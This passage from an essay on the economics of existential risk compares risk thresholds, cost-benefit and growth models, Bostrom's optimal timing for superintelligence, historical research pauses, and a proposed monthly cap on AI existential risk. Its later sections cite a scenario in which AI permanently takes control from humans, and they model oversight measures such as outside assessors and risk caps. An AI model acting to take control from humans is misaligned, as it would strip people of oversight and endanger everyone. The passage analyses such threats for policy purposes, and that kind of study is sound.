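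The same method can adjust the limit for extinction. Suppose a chemical site is worth $100 million a year to society and sits exactly on HSE's line, where frequency times deaths is 0.01 a year. That is one expected death for every $10 billion of benefit. At the same ratio, a technology worth $100 trillion could cause 10,000 expected deaths, equivalent to a 1 in 800,000 chance of human extinction. If the site were worth only $1 million a year, the limit would be 1 in 8,000. Even with delay, the firm would still be taking a 0.5% chance of human extinction, which is 40 times that limit. Large benefits therefore raise the limit a great deal, but industrial standards would probably still rule out a 0.5% risk. Permitting it would require arguing that those standards are too strict for this technology.

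The best reason for a fixed limit, and also for a flat refusal, is that the people doing the calculation will have a stake in the answer. A cost-benefit analysis gives the firm several numbers to adjust, and small exaggerations multiply. The benefit of delay is 50 times its cost, but if the firm cut the value of lives to a third, cut the risk removed by waiting to a fifth, and quadrupled the cost of delay, immediate deployment would come out ahead. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the firm would have to understate one number, the 1% risk, by a factor of 100. That is harder to hide, though still possible when honest estimates already differ by that much.

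People may still be tempted to cheat under a risk threshold, because it makes a low estimate more valuable. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and having different people estimate each step towards a disaster, so that none of them controls the final figure. Regulators may also have to make their own estimates, which takes a lot of expertise. A risk threshold is simpler to state than a cost-benefit analysis but not necessarily much easier to enforce.

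British inspectors avoid much of this difficulty by starting with concrete precautions. HSE expects every site to follow good practice whatever its estimated risk, so a dangerous machine needs a guard even if somebody uses it for only a few minutes. AI regulators could likewise require secure storage of a model, tests by outsiders and a proven way to shut it down, and inspectors could check these without agreeing on the probability of extinction. Regulators would still need some idea of the tolerable risk to decide how strict those requirements should be, and whether any set of precautions was good enough to let a firm deploy the model.

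## How much existential risk could the benefits justify?

Refusing a technology can be risky, because the world may be in danger without it and people may die whom it would have saved. A fixed limit on risk doesn't account for this, because it treats refusal as the safe choice.

### Technologies that could rescue or ruin

Most people would refuse to play Russian roulette for a million dollars. Someone who was broke and needed the money to cure a serious illness might consider it. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) applies this comparison to technologies that would greatly improve human life if they worked but could end civilisation if they failed. The worse things would be without the technology, the stronger the case for taking the risk.

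Cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere could be such a technology. Without it, global warming might eventually make much of the world's land too hot and humid for mammals at times. When the wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity, passes 35°C, people can't cool themselves by sweating and die unless they find air conditioning. The particles would prevent this, but they drop out of the atmosphere within about five to ten years. If a war or pandemic stopped people from replacing them, the survivors would also face the sharp warming mentioned earlier. Baum thinks this "double catastrophe" could cause human extinction.

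The danger grows with time, because the warming could last for centuries. Baum cites estimates that the chance of nuclear war is between 0.1% and 1% a year. Over 500 years, that gives a 39% chance of at least one nuclear war at the lower rate and more than 99% at the higher one.

Baum concludes that if civilisation could survive ordinary warming but not a sudden halt to the cooling, it may be best to do without the particles, however painful the warming and however unlikely the halt. Taken literally, this has the same fault as the lexicographic rules described earlier, since it would justify any amount of suffering to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk. Caution can be justified without such a strong claim if a war or pandemic is likely to interrupt the cooling eventually. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is a better option, because it makes both ordinary warming and any sudden warming less severe.

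Baum also applies the dilemma to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across many fields as people do. Suppose launching it has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else without it. If AGI would remove the other dangers, launching it raises the chance of survival from 40% to 50%. But timing also matters, because the 60% risk might be spread over centuries, in which billions of people could live and perhaps find a safer remedy, while the 50% risk comes all at once.

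### The break-even risk

The invented firm's technology is worth $100 trillion to society, and extinction would cost $8,000 trillion. The benefits can therefore justify an extinction risk of at most 100/8,000, or 1.25%. Deploying now, at a risk of 1%, is better than abandoning the technology by an expected $20 trillion, but waiting is better than either.

By the same arithmetic, a technology worth ten times as much would justify accepting a risk of 12.5%, and one worth $8,000 trillion would justify accepting almost certain extinction. The mistake is to count every dollar as equally valuable. People who are already rich gain little from more money, far less than they would lose by dying.

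### Faster growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, took account of this in two models of AI and economic growth. A journal version followed in 2024.

In the first model, AI raises consumption per person by a fraction g for each year that people use it, and each year of use carries a chance δ of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as g is greater than δ × v, so people should stop when

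v = g/δ

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times consumption per person, so v starts at 6. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1% a year, people should stop when v reaches 10. How rich they are by then depends on η, the measure used earlier of how fast an extra dollar loses value. (Jones writes it as γ.)

| η | Rise in consumption | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
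|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If η is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. If η is 2, well-being has a ceiling. On a scale where an average American's life today is worth 6 units a year, infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. The size of the risk matters just as much. At 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so people should not use the AI at all for any of these values of η.

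In the second model, people either adopt the AI permanently or never use it, and all the extinction risk comes at the start. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. With AI, it either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, which economists call a singularity. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting, first if AI has no effect on mortality and then if it cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

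| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Unlimited wealth would take people from 6 units to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven if they would otherwise never get any richer. But at the rate at which Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, so the risk worth taking is only one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

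Lower mortality changes the answer because the model puts no such ceiling on the value of extra years of life. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and the tolerable risk at η = 2 from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units", since both concern whether people live or die. A strong case for accepting a large risk would therefore need evidence that AI will lower death rates through better medicine, not just that it will speed up growth.

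These results also imply disagreement between rich and poor, because poor people have more reason to gamble on growth.

Jones gives AI a generous growth rate and makes the alternatives look worse than they are, because consumption in the first model stops growing when people stop using AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added 2% growth without AI and spread the extinction risk over the years of use. With η close to 1, these changes shortened the best period of use from 37 years to 15 and cut the total risk from about 31% to 14%. In another case, the best choice changed from using AI for a while to not using it at all.

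Houlden also considered a six-month pause that lowered the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. The pause was worthwhile only if η was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. At best, it raised the value of the future by about 3%. Houlden's figures for the ideal length of a pause deserve less weight because in August 2025 he found an error in the code used to calculate them.

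Later economists have mostly upheld Jones's cautious result. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that with realistic attitudes to risk, society may do best to forgo AI that can replace all human labour if nobody can eliminate the danger of extinction. This conclusion reverses only if well-being has no upper limit.

### A chance to live for 1,400 years

Jones considers AI that doubles life expectancy. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a much larger gain. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure every disease and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die each day, and everyone now alive will die eventually unless something changes. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die during surgery but will die before long without it.

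The paper takes a person-affecting view and considers only people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level for life, people would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported a range of 1,200–1,400 years in November and noted that the estimate remains theoretical.

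Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and that a launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, making 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

A better life raises the limit in the same way as a longer one. If life became twice as good but stayed the same length, people could accept a risk of up to 50%. If it also lasted 60 years, the limit would be 67%.

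*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. At that risk, launching it would raise life expectancy if people went on to live for 1,400 years, but not if they lived for 60. A 50% risk is also far above the maximum acceptable risk in Jones's model when η is 2 or 3.

The 97% limit also rests on the assumption that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as valuable. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. Bostrom adjusts for this using a figure from health research, which implies that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of about 0.74. This lowers the simple rule's limit only from 97% to 93%, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40.

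### How long to wait

Launching now is rarely the only alternative to never launching. If researchers can make AI safer, waiting lowers the risk of extinction, but some people will die before the launch. In Bostrom's basic model, the initial risk p falls by a constant fraction each year. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln(p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r measures how fast the risk falls. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g). When the formula gives a negative number, people should launch immediately. The table applies it to three initial risks.

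| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 5% | Launch now | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, waiting a year lowers it only to 49.5%, while one person in 40 dies in the meantime. Each of those people would have had a 50% chance of a very long life if the launch had gone ahead, so waiting loses more than it gains. If the risk falls by 90% a year, waiting is worthwhile at first, but after less than two years so little risk remains that further delay loses more lives than it saves. The longest waits are justified at rates between these extremes, when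 each year still removes a useful amount of risk.

The model greatly overstates the harm of short delays. A death rate of one in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but most people alive today are not close to death. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or one in 130. Using that rate in the formula lengthens the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year from eight months to about 11 years. The true best wait is somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Bostrom's case for modest delays is therefore weaker than his figures suggest, although the 97% limit doesn't depend on this assumption.

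Even with the lower death rate, life extension could reverse the firm's choice in the invented example. Suppose the technology would also prevent nearly all deaths as soon as the firm deployed it. A two-year delay would save an expected 40 million people by halving the 1% risk of extinction, but around 125 million would die in the meantime. On a person-affecting view, the firm should deploy now. But new treatments take years to reach everyone, and if deploying now saved fewer than 40 million of those 125 million people, waiting would again be better.

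Bostrom also considers people who care less about years in the distant future. A very long life is worth less to them, so they should wait longer. With his original death rate, a 3% discount rate lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, they should launch at once, because each year of waiting postpones the better life. When the improvement in quality is large enough, discounting favors an earlier launch, since it makes postponed benefits worth less.

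Even an infinitely good life would not always justify launching immediately. With the same discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, people should still wait if the risk is above 34%, because waiting makes them more likely to reach that life.

Another version of the model lets the rate of safety progress change over time. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have built a system capable of superintelligence, when they can study it directly and use it to help with the work. Progress would then slow as the easiest problems ran out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it. Safety tests can make a flexible launch date better than a fixed one, because developers can launch earlier if a system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. All this assumes that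 this burst of progress happens, for which the paper offers plausible reasons but no data.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an earlier launch would suit them better. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the delay. The delay would lengthen instead if a person who reached about 70 had already had a full life, because the young would then have the most to lose. He thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

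### Objections to Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's simple rule is based on everyone getting the long life, but real treatments might reach only some people. If a tenth of the population lived for 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, average life expectancy would be 176 years, and the rule would permit a risk of up to 77%. The average doesn't show that any risk would be a pure loss for the other nine-tenths.

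Critics object that the rule treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. It would therefore come close to approving a plan that killed 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. Extinction is arguably even worse than such a plan, since the surviving 3% could rebuild. Jones acknowledges a similar problem in his own model, where a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people see a difference, which could justify more cautious limits.

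Bostrom replied that the 97% figure only shows when launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not what risk is acceptable, and that the simple rule leaves out how the gains are shared. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from letting technology advance, even when the numbers match. This is a fair answer about the 97%, but it does less to defend his later models, which also add up years of life regardless of who gets them.

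A second objection is that people alive today care about more than their own lifespans. Many want their children to flourish and humanity to continue. Bostrom argues that concern for grandchildren, which favours waiting, roughly cancels out concern for elderly parents, which favours speed. That leaves out the wish for humanity to survive, which makes a large difference even if it is modest. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, the basic model gives a wait of about 9 years and a 32% risk at launch. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16%.

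Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and said that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible moral outlook. He thinks governments in practice come closer to serving existing citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. Government budgets are largely consistent with this. But governments still give future people some weight, since they plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead.

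Longer lives might also come from ordinary medicine, or from AI built only for medical research. If those could raise the average remaining lifespan to 200 years, the limit in the simple rule would fall from 97% to 86%. If they could eventually raise it to 1,400 years, superintelligence would add nothing to lifespan and could justify no risk on that ground. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would be a reason to wait. He thinks that if people knew age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk would be very low. But his main calculations leave out the chance of such a breakthrough, which makes the case for haste look stronger than it is. Some critics suggest preserving people's bodies or brains at low temperatures until medicine can revive them. Bostrom answers that hardly anyone has chosen this, even though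 it has been available for decades.

The models also leave out fates worse than death. A small group that controlled superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and a long life would then be no benefit. Bostrom points out that, on the other hand, an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. Neither possibility has a reliable probability estimate, but both are reasons to distrust a risk limit stated to the nearest percentage point.

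Bostrom's comparison with an operation also raises the question of consent. A surgeon who had calculated that an operation would lengthen a patient's life would still need the patient's permission to perform it, but nobody has asked 8 billion people whether they want superintelligence. Some would turn down a life of 1,400 years even if it carried no risk. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could push development into secret or military projects. That is a sensible limit on what the paper claims, but it doesn't answer the objection about consent.

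### Counting future generations

Person-affecting views appeal to people who think that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that someone who never exists does not miss anything. These views also imply that nothing would be wrong if everyone alive today happily agreed to be the last generation, which many people reject.

Extinction is a much greater loss if future people count. With the 10^16 future lives mentioned earlier, halving a 1% risk of extinction would save an expected 50 trillion lives, far more than the 125 million lost during a two-year delay. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be right on this view if they lowered existential risk. The two views can therefore support opposite decisions about the same launch.

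Counting future people does not always favour caution. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and η = 2, giving the future much more weight lowers the tolerable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no effect on mortality. But if AI halves mortality, the same change raises the tolerable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. This result assumes that people would never achieve the same improvement without AI, which is hard to believe over thousands of years. Without that assumption, most of the case for accepting so high a risk disappears.

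Adding up lives can also lead to reckless gambles. In one of Baum's examples, AGI has a 51% chance of doubling the population with no loss in quality of life and a 49% chance of killing everyone. The expected population rises by 2%, so a simple sum of lives favours launching it. Humanity would have about a one in 800 chance of surviving ten such gambles in a row.

If humanity's future is very large, protection against later catastrophes is the benefit that matters most. A one-off risk is then worth taking roughly when the technology would remove a greater risk of extinction from other causes. In the invented example, waiting and then deploying the technology would be better than abandoning it if it lowered the later risk by more than 0.5 percentage points. If it gave no such protection and its other benefits did not last, $100 trillion in benefits would be far too little to justify deploying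 it.

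## When is it better to wait?

Delay has come out better than immediate deployment under almost every method so far, because waiting two years halves the risk of extinction in the hypothetical example. The example doesn't specify how. If the firm did nothing useful in those two years, society would lose $800 billion of benefits and still face the same 1% risk. Whether waiting helps depends on what people learn or build in the meantime, and on how dangerous the world is during the delay.

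### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied the idea to a wilderness that somebody wants to develop. People can build later on land they have preserved, but they can't restore a wilderness after building on it. If they expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The economist Claude Henry reached much the same result that year and called it the irreversibility effect.

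We can turn the invented decision into a two-period example. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the technology would kill everyone and a 99% chance that it is harmless, and that two years of tests would show which is true. The table gives the net benefit to society compared with abandoning the technology now.

| Plan | If it is harmless (99%) | If it is deadly (1%) | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
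| Deploy now | $100 trillion | −$7,900 trillion | $20 trillion |
| Test for two years, then decide | $99.2 trillion | $0 | $98.2 trillion |
| Abandon now | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A firm that compared only the expected benefits and the expected harm would deploy now and gain $20 trillion on average. Waiting is worth $78.2 trillion more, because the firm can still decide not to deploy after it sees the results.

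The tests don't have to be good to justify the delay. If they never raised a false alarm, they would need to catch a deadly technology only about 1% of the time. If they caught a deadly technology half the time and flagged a harmless one as deadly one time in ten, waiting would still be worth about $29 trillion more than deploying now. But if no result could change the firm's decision, the option would be worth nothing and the delay would cost $0.8 trillion.

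In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) applies this to regulation. He argues that regulators who don't yet know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it later. He adds that there are sometimes irreversible harms on all sides, and that regulation can cause them. For example, patients may die while a treatment waits for approval. Such deaths are central to Bostrom's models of delay.

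### Two pauses in biology

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other gave them genes from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

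The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules in June 1976. Meanwhile, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss bred a strain of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and NIH approved it later that year.

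Scientists used the pause in recombinant DNA research mostly to design containment, and they learned how dangerous the work was only after it had resumed. In the late 1970s, NIH researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria under the strictest containment and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself, and NIH began to relax its rules in 1979.

The seven-month halt did little harm, but the rules that followed did more. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to use a British military laboratory with the required containment, and the attempt failed. Genentech avoided the strictest rules by making the gene synthetically, and American regulators approved its insulin in 1982, so patients probably didn't wait much longer than they would have otherwise. The fears proved largely unfounded, but nobody knew that in 1974, and a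 short delay kept the choice open.

The second pause, on some gain-of-function research, was longer and taught scientists less. The US government was worried about research that makes a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Then, in the summer of 2014, a government laboratory may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH building. That October the government stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. NIH halted 21 projects at first and later let ten continue.

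The government commissioned a study of more than 1,000 pages from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The study could compare the risk of altered viruses with that of natural ones, but it had too little data on laboratory accidents and human error to estimate how likely a pandemic was. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a special review for the most worrying proposals.

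The three-year pause produced a review procedure but not the most important number, the accident rate. The government could have used the time to collect accident data, which would not have required anyone to make a dangerous virus. Some researchers lost years of work, including work on animal models for testing treatments, and nobody can tell whether the pause prevented an accident. The pause applied only to US government funding, so laboratories with other funding could carry on. The dispute was still unsettled in May 2025, when President Trump ordered another halt to funding.

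### Adopting a technology gradually

Governments can choose a course between a complete halt and full deployment. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, some sectors that have already switched will be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's power, because the abilities that make it useful also make its misuse worse.

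As long as no disaster happens, people become more confident that none will. In the main numerical example, there is a 20% chance at the start that the technology is dangerous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to happen. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch once

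Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is how much more the new technology (N) produces than the old one (O). On the right, μ is the chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a dangerous technology causes its disaster, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the loss if all this happens, which is the old technology's output plus the damage in excess of what the new one produces. The damage is δ times the sector's output, ρ is the discount rate, and each g is a growth rate.

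Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the sectors would be unable to stop using the new technology after a disaster, and that damage ranges from one to five times output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years, but if the new one improves by 3.8% a year, it should take almost 60. Faster improvement lengthens the wait for full adoption because it makes a future disaster worse, and because the benefits are so far in the future that a short delay hardly reduces them. Under their formula, the safest sectors should still adopt the faster technology sooner, starting after about nine years instead of 18.

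The 60-year figure is very sensitive to the gap between the discount rate and the new technology's growth rate (ρ − g_N). With a discount rate of 4%, the gap is 1.4 percentage points for the slower technology and 0.2 for the faster one, so the same damage counts seven times as much for the faster one. Acemoglu and Lensman show that adoption falls to zero as the growth rate approaches the discount rate. The direction of the result is more believable than the number of years, but it reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits.

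A more serious problem for existential risk is the model's assumption that society learns about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology, and so can discover it with little exposure. That may be reasonable for disinformation or cyberattacks. But a technology that kills everyone the first time it fails gives no such warning, and years without a disaster are little evidence of safety if nobody has deployed it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the economist Joshua Gans found that learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption.

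In the model, private firms switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could slow them down, but a uniform tax can't change the order in which sectors switch. If the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable, a government can do better by keeping the technology out of those sectors until the risk is low enough and letting firms in other sectors decide for themselves.

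### Speed limits that change with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models two ways of learning about a technology's effects. People learn by doing, when wider deployment reveals new effects, and by waiting, when the effects of an existing deployment become clear with time alone. Learning by doing is risky because nobody in the model can undo an expansion, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

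In the model, a firm decides how fast to expand a technology. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more eager to expand than society is because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. The regulator doesn't know exactly how eager the firm is or what the firm will learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that the regulator set a legal limit at each date, equal to the level it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information, and adjust the limit as evidence comes in.

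They prove that no other system of limits or taxes gives society a better result in the worst case, which is a firm that knows nothing the regulator doesn't. Such a firm might expand up to the limit, and society would then do as well as if the regulator had been in charge. A better-informed firm sometimes stays below the limit. Because the firm is keener to expand than society is, its restraint is a sign that society should want restraint too. The limit is also the only such policy that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

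NIH's rules on recombinant DNA worked roughly this way, starting strict and loosening as experiments gave reassuring results. But the guarantee covers only the worst case, so another policy might do better on average. It also requires a regulator who can see how far a firm has expanded and stop it from going further. Limiting the speed of expansion can't make a step safe if the danger is the same at any scale. If the hypothetical firm's technology could kill everyone from a single machine, a small trial would carry the whole 1% risk.

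Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slowing down can allow time to learn and to develop protections such as new laws, vaccines or AI safety research. Their result still holds if a dangerous technology can become safe in the meantime, even if making it safe is harder at a larger scale.

### When faster growth is safer

Waiting is dangerous if the world is already in a risky state. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that in that case, faster technological development can lower the total risk, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

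Only state risk grows with the time the world spends in a dangerous stage. Suppose the world has to pass through a stage with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year before it develops the technology that makes it safe. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the risk falls to 4.9%. If progress stops halfway, the 0.2% annual risk continues indefinitely.

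Wealth strengthens the argument, because richer people will give up more consumption for safety. In the model, the hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. Society lowers x by banning risky products or paying for precautions. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling A doubles the hazard rate and halving x divides it by four, so doing both halves the hazard rate and leaves consumption unchanged. Under good policy, the hazard rate may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve.

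Waiting reduces step risk only if moving faster makes each step more dangerous. If each new technology carries the same risk at any speed, like each pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, the pace doesn't change the total risk. If haste makes each step riskier, going slower helps, unless better safety policy offsets the added risk.

The conclusion also requires that governments eventually respond sensibly to danger, and that safety technology speeds up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves at a fixed pace, whatever happens elsewhere, while dangerous technology accelerates. Humanity then has a chance of surviving indefinitely if the dangerous technology grows slowly enough, but faster growth reduces that chance to zero. This exception could well apply to AI, if AI systems gain abilities faster than researchers learn to control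 them.

In the latest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, growing faster makes people richer and safer. They do not oppose regulating dangerous technologies, since much of the safety in their model comes from regulation that gets stricter as people get richer. Their argument is therefore much stronger against slowing all technology than against delaying one dangerous product, such as the invented firm's.

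### A monthly cap on existential risk

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, set out several ways to slow AI development in the United States in *How to pace the US frontier*. The most ambitious would cap the existential risk that each leading company may create in a month, for example at 1%. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

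A risk cap of 1% a month is very loose. Three companies that each took a 1% risk every month would together create a risk of about 30% in a year. The AI Futures Project calls the 1% figure "enormously high" and contrasts it with the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour, but proposes it because it thinks the alternative is much worse. In its worked example, AI developed at full speed goes from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, and there is a 75% chance that it permanently takes control from humans. The group thinks the cap could lower that chance to about 40% without letting China take the lead.

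The same plan also includes a promise to limit the delay. By its estimate, a rival could catch up in roughly twelve months if the leading companies stopped. A regulator would therefore want to keep the risk below the cap without delaying any advance by more than about a year. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether the regulator can promise both.

Whether it is better to wait depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power between making its systems more capable, making them safer and serving customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that cuts the hazard rate of every later system by the same proportion. The danger is partly a state risk, which comes from having a system in use, and partly a step risk, which comes from each advance to a stronger system.

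Gan sets the cap at a hazard rate of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a rate of 2.82 a month just from being in use, which would mean a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. The regulator can check whether the cap is achievable as follows:

- The rate has to fall by a factor of 2.82/0.0492, or about 57.
- Halving it 5.8 times achieves that, since 2^5.8 is roughly 57.
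- If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the research takes at least 17.2 months (before rounding).
- The company has 30 months, made up of 18 months of development at full speed and 12 months of permitted delay.

The safety research fits within the 30 months if it is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive (17.2/30), no policy can keep both promises. Even at 57%, the research would need all the computing power for the full 30 months, leaving none to develop the system.

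Gan therefore tests a plan that a company could carry out. The company puts all its computing power into safety for the first year, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research can use the rest. This plan keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan doesn't know whether some other plan would work.

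At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed with research as productive as assumed. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. Most of the loss falls in the first 30 months, when they get nothing. It looks small over five years because computing power grows so fast that most of the value comes later.

With better evidence about safety research, the promises could be kept with less loss of service to customers. If the regulator could rule out that safety research is less productive than assumed, the company could spend 7.5 months on safety before resuming development, then divide its computing power among all three uses. Customers would lose 4.1% of services over five years, and the chance of catastrophe would again be about 8%.

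### What the 8% depends on

The calculation is simple, but most of its inputs are judgments. The 18 months, the 75% and 40% risks, the three companies and the one-year limit on delay come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan chose other inputs for illustration, such as how the danger rises as AI improves and how much extra computing power speeds up safety research.

The productivity of safety research is the weakest input, because Gan inferred it from the judgment that the cap would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. He treated the cap as a one-year pause at the start and calculated that, to produce that fall, a month of ordinary safety work would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger. This figure isn't evidence that safety research works, because Gan started from the opinion that it does.

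If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make things worse. One proposal reserves 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety. Gan's version has the same safety share and slows development by a year. If the research is useless, this version raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous system. Another proposal, which would let companies use only older models for AI research, raises it by 16.8 points in the same circumstances.

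The cap alone does little to limit total risk, because a company could stay just below it for all 30 months and the total risk would still reach 77%. The plan's total risk is 8% because its hazard rate is far below the cap for most of that time. A limit on total risk would protect people more directly.

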